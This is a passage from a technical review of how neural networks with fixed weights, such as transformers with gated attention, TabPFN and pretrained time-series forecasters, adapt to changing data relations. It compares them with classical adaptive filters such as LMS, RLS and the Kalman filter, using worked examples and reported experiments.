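| 7 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| 20 | −0.76 | 0.67 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 101 | −1.00 | −0.005 |

With λ = 0.9, the estimate has the right sign after 7 new examples. Without forgetting (λ = 1), it takes 101, and it would take 1,001 if the old slope had lasted for 1,000 examples, so a long, consistent past makes the network slower to adapt. With λ = 0.9, the length of the past hardly matters, because about half of the weight is always on the last seven examples.

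Fast forgetting makes the estimate less precise when the targets are noisy. For a constant slope, the estimate with λ = 0.9 is never more precise than a plain average of 19 examples, however long the sequence. The method also needs the correct targets soon after each prediction. If they arrive 30 steps late, the estimate changes sign 37 steps after the reversal instead of 7.

### Experiments with drifting coefficients

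Qin and colleagues tested the layer on sequences of 100 examples with ten inputs. They tried a range of values for λ, each fixed for the whole run, and found that the best one was below 1 when the coefficients drifted. Their theory puts the best λ at γ for some simplified cases with many uncorrelated inputs, but the two are not equal in general. Equality makes sense in the simplified cases because coefficients j steps apart have a correlation of about γ^j, so weighting an example j steps old by γ^j discounts it in proportion to how informative it still is.

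They also compared the layer with two classical adaptive filters, least mean squares (the rule with η above) and recursive least squares (the weighted regression above, updated after each example). They report that the layer had lower errors. But they chose the layer's λ from a range of values, while they fixed the learning rate of least mean squares at 0.01 and the forgetting factor of recursive least squares at 0.98. The last row below is a separate calculation that assumes uncorrelated inputs with variance 1.

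| Mean squared error | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.85 | γ = 0.925 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least mean squares | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| Recursive least squares | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 2.03 |

For most values of γ, the filters did little better than no model because they were set to adapt too slowly for this drift. At γ = 0.8, the coefficients lose half their correlation with their earlier values in about three steps, but a filter with a forgetting factor of 0.98 takes 34 steps to halve an example's weight. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a trained layer can beat a well-tuned filter.

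The task is also hard for the layer because ten coefficients drift at once and each example supplies just one equation about them. Under the same assumption about the inputs, the layer's expected error at λ = γ = 0.95 is about 0.71, only 30% below the error from predicting zero. Stacking more layers reduced the error further. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers track changes at different speeds, though they have no proof for more than one layer.

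In two further experiments, the researchers replaced the attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with either plain or gated linear attention. After further training, and with worked examples in the prompt, the gated version was more accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Qin and colleagues attributed this to better adaptation to changing data. But the labels in these prompts follow the same rule throughout, so the tests don't isolate the effect of drift. If λ = 0.9 applies to every token (a word or piece of a word), a token fifty places back has a weight of only 0.005 within a layer. The gain could therefore come from giving more weight to nearby words, which helps with any text.

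### Weighing every possible change point

A single forgetting factor discards old examples at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. It would be better to keep all the examples until a sudden change and then discard them all at once, but this requires inferring when the change happened.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, show that a transformer with fixed weights can do this. In their problem, one set of linear coefficients produces the targets up to an unknown point and an independent set produces them afterwards, with random noise throughout. They construct weights that carry out the calculation in four stages:

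1. **Prefix sums.** An attention layer averages x_i x_iᵀ, x_i y_i and y_i² over all the examples up to each position. Multiplying by the number of examples turns these averages into running totals.
2. **Candidate segments.** For each possible change point k, the network subtracts the totals at k from the latest totals. This leaves the sums for the examples after k, which are A_k and c_k for a regression on those examples alone.
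3. **Posterior weights.** The network computes coefficients (A_k + κI)⁻¹c_k for each candidate, where κ pulls them towards zero if there are few examples. It also gives each candidate a weight α_k, the probability that the change happened at k given all the examples so far.
4. **Averaged prediction.** The output is Σ α_k m_k, where m_k is the prediction from candidate k's coefficients.

The reversing slope shows how the second stage helps. Five examples after the reversal, the running total of xy is 95, and dividing it by all 105 examples gives a slope of 0.90. Subtracting the total at the change point, which was 100, and dividing by the five examples since then gives (95 − 100)/5 = −1, exactly the new slope.

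The hard part is finding the right k. Suppose the targets have noise of variance 1 and the slope can only be 1 (the old value) or −1 (the new one). A new example with xy = −1 is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the new slope as under the old. Three such examples multiply the odds in favor of the new slope by about 400, while fading with λ = 0.9 still gives a slope of 0.46 after the same three examples. In the problem that Dudley and colleagues study, the new coefficients could take any value, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

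Their proof sketch seems to contain a mistake. It scores each candidate only by how well it explains the examples after k, assuming that the earlier ones cancel out. They don't, because different candidates put different examples before the change. This seems easy to fix, since the prefix sums also contain what is needed to score the earlier segment.

The size of the network depends on how precisely the input specifies the change point, because the construction needs one attention head (a separate attention calculation within a layer) for each candidate position. If the input gives the exact position, a single head is enough. If it gives only a range, the network needs one head for each position in the range, and with no information it needs a head for nearly every earlier position.

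### The 30-example test

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Dudley and colleagues therefore trained transformers on sequences of 30 examples, with the change at a random point between the 10th and the 20th. They then tested the transformers on 5,000 sequences in which the change always came after the 12th example. Some versions received no information about the timing. Others received the range of possible change points, the exact point from the start, or the exact point only after the change.

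The version that knew the change point from the start had the lowest error before the change because it could rely fully on the old coefficients, while the others had to allow for a change that might already have happened. At the change, the error spiked in every version. The informed version had no data from the new regime yet, so it made an uninformed guess. The others kept applying the old coefficients, and according to the paper their errors were almost ten times the baseline. One step later, the version that was told of the change afterwards had caught up with the informed one. The versions that had to infer the change needed several more examples.

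No method could have avoided the spike, because nothing in the earlier examples indicated when the change would come, so the transformer should be compared with the best possible use of the same information. When the range was known, the transformer's error closely tracked that of Bayesian model averaging, the exact calculation that the four stages approximate. When the exact point was known, its error closely matched that of a regression on data from the current regime only. Dudley and colleagues got similar results with sequences in which each state depends on the previous one.

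In one variant, the new coefficients were nearly the negatives of the old ones, so the best response is to keep the old examples and reverse their sign. A transformer trained on such sequences, with the time of the change known in advance, did about as well as a regression that uses this relation. The construction in the proof has no mechanism for doing this, so training on sequences that contain the regularity can produce a better procedure than the one the researchers designed.

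Similar errors don't show that a trained network goes through the same four stages internally. The theory also covers only linear tasks with a single change. The version given no information about the timing could still learn from the training sequences that exactly one change always came between the 10th and 20th examples, so by the 21st it could infer that the old coefficients were obsolete. A monitoring system has no guarantee of how many changes will occur or when.

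### Supplying the time of a change

Dudley and colleagues then studied disease surveillance data from Thailand for 1980 to 2021, a period with several changes in health policy. They used TabPFN, a transformer trained on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the missing targets in further rows without changing its weights. The researchers gave it the time series around other policy changes as examples, along with the target series up to the current date, and had it forecast the next three values.

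In two of the three versions, each row also included how far it was from the policy change. This reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts starting shortly before the change. These forecasts extended past the change, and without its date TabPFN continued the old pattern. The advantage shrank after the change, as data from the new regime accumulated. All three versions also had an input indicating whether the policy would push cases up or down, so the 25% measures only the value of the timing.

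In a second test, TabPFN forecast the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index a day ahead. Adding the distance to the nearest interest-rate announcement reduced the average error for both.

In these tests, someone who knew when the change would come gave TabPFN the date. This is often possible with laws, price changes or software releases. The date works much like the marker m in the four-unit example, except that TabPFN can learn what the date means from other series in its input. But the tests provide little evidence of how well TabPFN detects unannounced changes. Dudley and colleagues suggest that their method's success on these messier data makes the limits of their theory less serious in practice. That success is only weak evidence for their suggestion, because the method no longer had to infer the change point, which is the difficult part of the theory.

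### Learning from artificial drift

A network can also be trained on drifting data from the start, as Helli, Schnurr and colleagues did in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024). They generated artificial tables with structural causal models, the systems of causes and noise described in the first section, whose parameters shifted over time. A second causal model controlled these shifts, so the drift followed patterns that a network could learn. After training on many such tables, the network takes in a new table with dated rows and predicts the targets of later rows in a single pass.

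On 18 artificial and real datasets, it averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. The alternatives included XGBoost, the original TabPFN and several training methods from the Wild-Time benchmark.

Like the methods that forecast parameters θ(t), this one extrapolates. Those methods learn a trend from a single dataset, whereas this network was trained on many kinds of drift and uses the table to identify which kind is present. If the user adds new labelled rows, the forecast changes without retraining. The network cannot predict a reversal if the table contains no sign of it, and how well it identifies the drift depends on how closely the artificial drift used in training resembles the real drift.

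### Choosing actions while rewards change

So far the network has received the correct target after each prediction, whatever it predicted. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the reward of the one it chose. If another action has become better, the learner can find out only by trying it.

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer with fixed weights can handle such changes nearly as well as any algorithm. Their measure is dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the action that is best at that moment. Over T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most of the order of

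min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T }

J is the number of stretches between changes, and Δ is the total size of the changes. With four stretches (J = 4) in 10,000 rounds (T = 10,000), √(JT) is 200, or 0.02 per round. As runs get longer, the bound on the loss per round approaches zero if the number of changes, or their total size, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If changes of the same size continue at the same rate, the bound stays constant.

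The transformer in the proof imitates an existing algorithm that runs copies of a simpler learner over short and long windows of recent data and restarts when a test suggests that the rewards have changed. Restarting discards all the old examples at once, whereas gated attention gradually reduces their influence and Bayesian averaging weighs several possible cut-off points.

The guarantee holds only if the number of training sequences grows as T³ log T and the network copies the algorithm's choices almost exactly. For T = 200 rounds, this requires about 42 million sequences, multiplied by an unknown constant. At the accuracy the result requires, the width of the construction's hidden layers grows as T⁴ log T, which is about 12 billion units for 200 rounds, again before a constant. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models readily meet the requirements for size and data, but this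 seems doubtful for the width.

Chen and colleagues' experiments used much less than the theorem assumes, a 16-layer network and 100,000 training sequences for each setting, so the theorem doesn't account for the results. In the harder test they multiplied the rewards by cos(2πbt), which turns the best action into the worst and back again. They trained the network on reversals every 25 to 100 rounds, then tested it on reversals about every 28 rounds and, slightly faster than in training, about every 20. Its regret was comparable to that of the specialised algorithms and sometimes lower. Irregular reversals would have been a harder test, because the cosine always started at the same point in its cycle and its period stayed constant within each sequence, so the network could predict the next reversal once it had inferred the period.

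## Where adaptation without weight changes breaks down

A network that reads recent examples still computes a fixed function of its input, which now includes those examples. The examples can fall outside the range that training covered, just as autumn dates did for the network that predicted fruit prices. Most of the experiments with adaptive networks described so far avoided this problem because the researchers drew the training and test sequences from much the same distribution.

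### Two standards for in-context learning

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025, revised 2026) separate two easily confused claims. Both concern a prompt that contains enough examples to determine one function g in a class, such as straight lines, followed by a new input x.

- In-distribution in-context learning: the prediction is within a small tolerance of g(x) when the function, the examples and x all come from the training distributions.
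- Distribution-independent in-context learning: the prediction is within the tolerance for every g in the class, every x for which g is defined, and every set of examples that determines g.

Ordinary least squares meets the distribution-independent standard for straight lines. Two exact points determine the slope and intercept, and the formula works as well for a slope of 500 as for a slope of 0.5. A network that had learned least squares would also handle both slopes. Success on new functions from the training distribution is weaker evidence that a network has learned least squares, because a procedure that works only for familiar slopes would also succeed. This matters for changing dependencies because a new relation may fall outside the range of the training sequences.

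### Polynomials with larger coefficients

Naim and colleagues trained transformers with 12 layers on polynomials, one network for each degree from 1 to 6. Each network trained on about 32 million prompts containing up to 41 points without noise. The inputs and the coefficients were spread evenly between −1 and 1. The researchers then widened the range of the coefficients and left the inputs as they were. For degree 1, straight lines, the results were:

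| Coefficients in the test | Mean squared error | Error as a share of the error from predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 |

Least squares stays exact in every row. The other degrees gave similar results, with errors between 29 and 38 at ten times the training range.

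The last column shows a more gradual decline than the cliff-shaped collapse Naim and colleagues describe. Larger coefficients produce larger targets, and predicting zero would give an error of about 44 in the bottom row. Even well outside the training range, the networks kept some ability to use the examples, but they did far worse than a method that needs only two points to get every answer right.

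A network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also did much worse on inputs between −1 and 0, so the failure did not require larger numbers. In another test, with ten inputs and nonlinear functions similar to some of TabPFN's artificial training data, tripling the input range raised the relative error from 0.23 to 0.77.

Training on a wider range helped, but it made the network less precise on small coefficients. A network trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 on coefficients in that range, compared with 4.29 for the original network. On coefficients between −1 and 1, however, its error was 0.01, compared with 0.000009 for the original. Its error also rose to 1.61 at ten times the original range. Training between −100 and 100 produced errors above 2,000 even on tests well inside that range, though Naim and colleagues don't attribute these errors to the architecture,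 since the targets were also enormous.

### Final normalisation and concentrated attention

Naim and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is final normalisation. Just before producing its output, a standard transformer subtracts the mean from its internal list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a trained scale and shift, but the size of the resulting numbers has a fixed limit, however large they were before. The output therefore has a limit too, whatever examples the transformer is given. Any line that isn't flat eventually exceeds this limit, so such a transformer cannot meet the distribution-independent standard over an unlimited range of inputs.

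Final normalisation does limit the network's output, but removing it did not reveal a general regression method. The researchers first removed it from a trained network to test whether the network was computing the right answer internally and normalisation was cutting it off. The error rose to 434 even on the training distribution, but this is hard to interpret because the output layer had only ever received normalised numbers. They therefore trained another network without final normalisation from the start. Its error was 0.0000044 on the training range, but 5.11 at five times that range and 35.98 at ten times, slightly worse than the original network's.

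The other proposed cause is concentrated attention. Standard attention turns the match scores z_j between the query and the items in the prompt into weights:

a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_r)

If the best match's score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, its attention weight among n items is at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)). With 41 items and a lead of 5, one item gets at least 79% of the weight. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of items as 1/Σ a_j², which is n when the weights are equal and 1 when a single item gets all the weight. When the new input came from a range nine times as wide as in training, this number fell to about 1.8 on average in the first layer, so each attention head drew on very few of the examples, although all of them were still in the prompt.

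The evidence that this causes the errors in the table is weaker. The measurement used new inputs outside the training range, whereas the errors in the table came from larger coefficients with familiar inputs. Flattening the attention weights, either after training or throughout it, did not restore accuracy. Linear attention, which has no exponential, still gave an error of 29.71 at ten times the training range. A network that averaged its encoded examples, with neither attention nor final normalisation, reached 41.92. All these results fit a more general explanation, which is that training determined what the networks computed for a limited range of prompts and left their behaviour elsewhere largely unconstrained.

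One design remained accurate beyond its training range. Its transformer received only the inputs and turned them into features, and a built-in ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients) used those features to fit the targets. The error rose from 0.0007 to only 0.08 at ten times the training range. Multiplying all the targets by ten multiplies this network's predictions by ten and its squared error by a hundred, which explains almost all of the increase. But the researchers could build in the right fitting rule only because they already knew it.

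### What task diversity buys

Training on more varied relations can make a network succeed on relations absent from its training data. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using linear relations with ten coefficients. The coefficients formed a vector of length 1, so each relation was a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training relations were within an angle φ of a fixed direction, while the test relations could point anywhere, including nearly the opposite way. Each prompt contained up to 50 examples.

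When φ was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on directions similar to those in training. Above that angle, they did about equally well in every direction. With noisy targets, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees. Networks with two, three and ten layers had the same threshold, so adding layers did not make up for less diverse training.

In ten dimensions, a training region with an angle of 120 degrees includes about 94% of all directions, so the networks had to generalise to only the remaining 6%. This still required extrapolation, because the farthest test directions were about 55 degrees from the nearest training direction. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions, although the region there includes only 75% of directions.

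The number of different training relations also mattered. Goddard and colleagues varied it from 4 to 2,048 and found that networks trained on too few relations failed on new ones even within the training region, so a wide region was not enough by itself.

Training on diverse relations also has a disadvantage when the prompt contains few examples. Networks trained on a narrow region beat least squares on relations from that region, because they had fewer possibilities to distinguish. The same narrowness makes them fail on relations outside it. If every training sequence has a slope between 0.5 and 1, the best possible predictor for those sequences averages over slopes in that range, so it will never use a slope of −0.8, no matter how many examples in the prompt fit it. The networks that generalised in every direction could do so only because they departed from the calculation that was optimal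 for their training distribution.

### New combinations of known functions

A relation can also change its form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one network on prompts that each came from a single wave, such as a multiple of sin x or cos 2x. For a second network, they replaced one type of wave with weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x, and kept the amount of training the same. These are the squared errors after 30 to 40 examples:

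| Function in the prompt | Trained on single waves | Trained with one type of sum | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves, average of four | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.101 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

Although the network trained with one type of sum had never trained on the three combinations in the table, it handled them far better than the other network did. More examples helped the other network much less. Its average error on combinations fell from 0.080 over the first ten examples to 0.049 after thirty, while the error of the network trained with sums fell from 0.022 to 0.0015. Waiting for more data after a change may therefore achieve little if training included no relations of the new form.

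Pretraining on large amounts of text did not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3 on function fitting and found the same pattern with nested functions. They also tested LLaMA-2 on requests requiring several software tools. With examples of such requests in the prompt, a version fine-tuned only on single-tool requests reached 26.3% accuracy, and a version fine-tuned on other tool combinations reached 32.0%. Without examples, the scores were 24.1% and 29.0%, so most of the gap between the two versions came from the fine-tuning data.

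The three papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their experiments changed different things. In the experiment by Goddard and colleagues, every direction produces targets with the same mean and variance, so a new direction changes the relation without making any individual number unusual. By contrast, the larger coefficients in the polynomial experiment change the relation and push the targets outside the range seen in training. Goddard and colleagues also tested coefficient lists of other lengths and reported success for shorter lists but not for longer ones, which agrees with the polynomial results.

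The papers differ more in how they explain the failures. Naim and colleagues emphasise the architecture, and their proof about bounded outputs holds whatever the training data. But their experiment with wider training ranges supports the view that, over a limited range, the coverage of the training data matters a great deal. None of the transformers that had to learn the fitting rule from data met the distribution-independent standard. For a developer, the practical question is whether the training sequences included relations similar to those a future change might produce.

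### Feedback, enough examples and room to hold them

In these three sets of experiments, the relation stayed the same throughout each prompt. A deployed network has to replace an old relation with a new one, which requires evidence from after the change.

Inputs alone may provide no evidence that a dependency has changed, as with the reversed proxy, so the network may need correct targets or some other feedback on its predictions. Forecasting is easier because each new value in the series shows how accurate the previous forecast was. A lender, by contrast, may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays.

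A long enough delay can make recent examples misleading. Suppose a proxy's correlation with the target switches between 0.8 and −0.8 every 30 days, and labels take 30 days to arrive. The newest labelled example then always comes from a period when the correlation had the opposite sign. A network that relied on its last few labelled examples would get the sign wrong for most of each period, and its error during that time would be 2.92, compared with 1 if it ignored the proxy. Training on sequences with the same delay and schedule could teach a network to reverse the sign, but that strategy would fail as soon as the schedule changed.

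The network also needs enough new examples. If d inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the noise in the targets has variance σ², least squares on m examples adds an expected error of

dσ²/(m − d − 1)

Suppose the new relation has ten coefficients that form a vector of length 1, as in the experiment by Goddard and colleagues, and the noise has variance 1. Estimating the coefficients from twenty examples of the new regime gives an added error of 1.11, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting zero. Fifty examples reduce it to 0.26 and a hundred to 0.11. A network can manage with fewer examples by using expectations from training, but it then depends on those expectations being right. If the relation changes again after twenty examples, even perfect memory of every example since the last change may not be enough.

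The examples have to fit into the context, the stretch of input the network can read at once. A longer context lets a pretrained forecaster use more of a series' history (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). After a permanent change, the additional history reflects the old relation and helps only if the network can discount it, for example through gated attention. If a regime recurs, a longer context may include its last occurrence. Some systems extend their memory by updating parameters during use, but then not all of their weights are fixed.

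### Pretraining without changes

A network is unlikely to learn to discount old examples if they never became obsolete in its training sequences. TabPFN and similar models are usually trained this way. According to *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026), standard pretraining picks one distribution for each artificial table, then draws all the labelled rows and the row to predict independently from it. The order of the rows therefore carries no information, and the network predicts best by giving old and new rows equal weight.

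A network that weights old and new rows equally adapts slowly after a long stable period, as in the reversing slope example. A user can avoid this by deleting the old rows, but has to know when the change happened. Adding a date column lets the network separate old rows from new ones, though it doesn't learn from standard pretraining that dates often mark changes.

Good results under covariate shift don't show that a model with fixed weights can follow changing dependencies. A statistical analysis of *TabPFN* (2025) reports that the model can sometimes outperform specialised methods under covariate shift, where the old rows still describe the right relation between variables. Under concept shift, that relation changes, so the old rows no longer describe it correctly. This is why the drift-resilient version of TabPFN and the transformers of Dudley and colleagues were trained on sequences that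 contained changes. What they learned still depends on which changes the researchers included.

### Two pretrained forecasters at the weekend

Pretrained time-series models such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM forecast a series from its recent history with their weights fixed. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that they generalise to new series but, unlike language models, not to new types of problem. According to experiments in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), their accuracy on a new series depends heavily on how closely its statistical properties match those of the pretraining data.

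Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested both models on real traffic data under nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends or from peak to off-peak hours. The models handle one kind of change by design. They subtract the mean m of the recent readings x, divide by their standard deviation s, make a forecast with a network g and then reverse the scaling:

f(x) = s · g((x − m)/s) + m

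If all the readings double, m and s double too, the input to g stays the same, and the forecast doubles. This fixes the problem with unfamiliar scales that made the polynomial networks fail. But when Naim and colleagues rescaled the targets in each prompt in a similar way, accuracy improved far outside the training range and got worse within it. The guarantee also requires the history and the future to change together, which doesn't happen when traffic halves overnight and the history still shows the old level.

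In seven of the nine cases, the models' average absolute error stayed about the same or fell. The clearest failure over time was on a dataset of vehicle counts from 716 sensors. Chronos-2's error was 29% higher at weekends than on weekdays, and TimesFM's was 8% higher, though the TimesFM increase could be due to chance. A plain historical average beat both models at weekends, although both beat it on weekdays.

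Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the context may explain the difference. Both models received the last 512 readings, which at one every 15 minutes cover 128 hours. At noon on Saturday, that history goes back to early Monday morning, so it contains five weekdays and no previous Saturday. By Sunday it contains a whole Saturday. A context of more than 672 readings would reach back a full week, but Bishi and colleagues tried only shorter ones, which remove old data without adding examples of the new regime. Cutting the history to 48 hours changed the weekend error by about 3%, and cutting it to 24 hours made both models worse.

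A context that doesn't include a Saturday doesn't always make weekend forecasts worse. On two traffic-speed datasets with even shorter contexts, errors were lower at weekends than on weekdays. Those forecasts were for only one hour ahead instead of three, and some weekend patterns are easier to predict.

Training coverage mattered here, as it did for the artificial functions. Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet, a network designed for traffic, on two samples of the same size. Its average weekend error was 15.35 vehicles per 15 minutes when the sample included weekends and 29.27 when it contained only weekdays. They also tried a rule that used the date to switch from Chronos-2 on weekdays to the historical average at weekends. The rule reduced the weekend error from 26.14 to 21.57 with no weight changes, but it needed labelled data from past weekends and a regime that could be identified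 in advance from the date.

Monitoring the readings would not have identified the problem. Bishi and colleagues measured how far the distribution of raw readings moved in each shift. For the vehicle counts, the distance was smallest of the three shifts for the move to weekends (55) and largest for the move to off-peak hours (142). Yet the absolute error fell by about a third in off-peak hours. The distance mostly reflected changes in the level of traffic, which the models remove before forecasting. How harmful a shift looks also depends on the measure of error. In off-peak hours, when there were few vehicles to count, the relative error of Chronos-2 rose by 63%.

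## Online weighting and the limits on tracking speed

Once labelled examples from a new regime start to arrive, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to leave on the old ones. Relying mostly on recent examples leaves so few that the estimate is noisy, while keeping more old examples averages out the noise but includes much that is out of date. Engineers studied this tradeoff long before deep learning, when they developed adaptive filters for tasks such as cancelling echoes on telephone lines. These filters are programs that correct their coefficients after every observation. Attention layers that act as adaptive filters are subject to the same tradeoff.

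### How long a memory should be

Suppose the ice-cream seller wants to know how many extra sales one extra degree brings. The true number b takes a random step every day, with mean 0 and variance q = 0.01, independent of all earlier steps. Statisticians call this a random walk. Each day also gives the seller one reading of b, with noise of variance r = 1. If the seller uses the average of the last n readings as tomorrow's estimate, its expected squared error is

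r/n + q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

The first term comes from noise and the second from lag. None of the n readings includes tomorrow's step, and only the latest includes today's, so the average leaves out all of tomorrow's step, (n − 1)/n of today's, and progressively less of each earlier one.

| Readings in the average | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
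| 5 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.222 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.338 | 0.348 |

The best memory length n is close to √(3r/q), about 17 here. If the step variance q were a hundredth as large, the best memory would be ten times as long.

### Three rules for updating an estimate

A plain average gives every reading in its window the same weight and then drops the oldest completely, while adaptive filters reduce each reading's weight gradually as it ages. The three standard rules for these filters use the latest forecast error, e = y − wᵀx, to correct the coefficients w, but they set the size of the correction differently.

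Least mean squares (LMS) uses a fixed step size μ:

w ← w + μxe

This is the learning rule that Younger and colleagues built into a network with fixed weights. If x is always 1, as for the seller's readings, the error on the random walk settles at μr/(2 − μ) from noise plus q/(μ(2 − μ)) from lag:

| Step size μ | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.508 |
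| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.347 |

The two parts are equal at μ = 0.1, where the total is almost at its minimum. *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* (Widrow, McCool and colleagues, 1976) derived the general rule of choosing the speed of adaptation that makes the two parts equal. It also found that both parts grow in proportion to the number of coefficients.

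Recursive least squares (RLS) adjusts the correction to the inputs it has received so far:

A ← λA + xxᵀ
w ← w + A⁻¹xe

Here λ is the forgetting factor and A is the recency-weighted sum from the earlier regression formula. After each example, w equals the solution of that regression, so the program doesn't have to solve it from scratch. *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (Zhang, 2022) explains why λ must be below 1 if the coefficients change. Without forgetting, A keeps growing and the corrections shrink towards zero. With x = 1, the thousandth reading moves the estimate by a thousandth of the error. With λ = 0.9, the correction settles at a tenth of the error, the same as LMS with μ = 0.1.

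RLS has an advantage over LMS when the inputs have very different scales or are strongly correlated, because A⁻¹ compensates for both. But forgetting can erase old information when no new information has replaced it. If the seller's town has no school holidays for 100 days, λ = 0.9 multiplies the evidence about holidays by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the next holiday then determines the holiday coefficient almost by itself. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) addresses this by forgetting only in directions where new data provide information. *A New Recursive Least-Squares Method with Multiple Forgetting Schemes* (2015) deals with coefficients that change at different rates, which a single λ cannot suit.

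The Kalman filter calculates the size of the correction from an explicit model of the change. For a single coefficient b that follows a random walk, with estimate b̂ and readings y = bx + noise, the updates are

K = vx/(x²v + r)
b̂ ← b̂ + K(y − b̂x)
v ← (1 − Kx)v + q

The number v is the expected squared error of b̂ as an estimate for the coming step. A new reading reduces it, and the next random step adds q. If the seller starts with v = 1, the gain K is 0.50 for the first reading, 0.34 for the second and 0.26 for the third, so the filter learns quickly while it knows little. K then settles at 0.095 and v at

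(q + √(q² + 4qr))/2 = 0.105

With q = 0 the gain would fall to zero instead. *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that the Kalman filter is then the same as RLS without forgetting, and that A⁻¹ is the variance of the error in the coefficients if the noise has variance 1.

If the steps and the noise are normally distributed and the seller has the right values of q and r, no estimate based on the same readings has a lower expected squared error. A trained transformer could match 0.105 on this problem but not beat it.

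A fixed weight is not subject to this limit at first, but its error keeps growing. If training found b exactly and the weight then stayed the same, its expected squared error after h days would be 0.01h. This is worse than the Kalman filter's error from day 11 onwards, and on day 100 it reaches 1, about the error of an estimate from a single reading. Even if a developer could restore the exact value every 20 days, the error would average 0.105, no better than the filter's.

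### Drift in one direction and several step sizes

The random walk is a fairly easy case for LMS because successive steps partly cancel. In *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020) derive a bound on the error from lag that is proportional to 1/μ for a random walk but to 1/μ² for drift whose average isn't zero. If b rises by exactly 0.1 every day, the squared step is still 0.01, but with μ = 0.1 the estimate ends up one unit behind and the error is 1.05 instead of 0.105. Even the best step size, about 0.31, gives an error of 0.29. A Kalman filter that also estimated the slope could remove the lag, but like the trend methods described earlier, it would overshoot when the trend reversed.

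Several adaptive parts may run at once and disturb each other. *A Variable Step Sizes Frequency Offsets-Compensated Least Mean Squares Algorithm* (2025) describes an algorithm with three step sizes, one for the filter's main coefficients and two for corrections to frequency errors in the signal. Adjusting the frequency corrections changes the best values of the main coefficients, so the algorithm causes some of the drift it has to follow. The paper chooses the three step sizes together by numerically minimising the total tracking error.

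More elaborate rules don't always track better. *A Probabilistic Least-Mean-Squares Filter* (2015) presents a version of LMS that adjusts its step size to the uncertainty of the estimate. In simulations where nothing changed, it came close to RLS with much less computation. On a real communication channel that changed over time, plain LMS and the new method tracked best, although every method's settings had been tuned for this test.

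### Weighting several predictors

A seller who doesn't know q can't calculate the best memory length, but can run filters with memories of 5, 17 and 100 days and give more weight to those that have done well. The same approach works for any set of predictors, such as networks trained in different years. Computer scientists call the predictors experts, and the standard method is exponential weights:

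w_i ∝ exp(−ηL_i)

L_i is the total loss of predictor i so far, and η is a learning rate. In each round, the forecaster multiplies each predictor's weight by exp(−η × that predictor's latest loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Old losses keep affecting the weights in this method because L_i counts every past loss in full. For example, with η = 0.5, predictor A might have a loss of 0 and predictor B a loss of 1 in each of 50 rounds, after which their losses swap. At the swap, A's weight is e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times B's. Each further round divides that ratio by only e^0.5, so the weights take another 50 rounds to become equal again.

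Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a small change called fixed share. After each update, every predictor gives up a share α of its weight. In a common version, the N predictors then divide the total equally:

w_i ← (1 − α)w_i + α/N

With α = 0.01, B's weight settles at about 1.3% during its bad period instead of falling towards zero, and it overtakes A's 8 rounds after the swap. In the original rule, a predictor gives its share only to the others, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes. With two predictors, sharing 1% equally is the same as passing 0.5% to the other.

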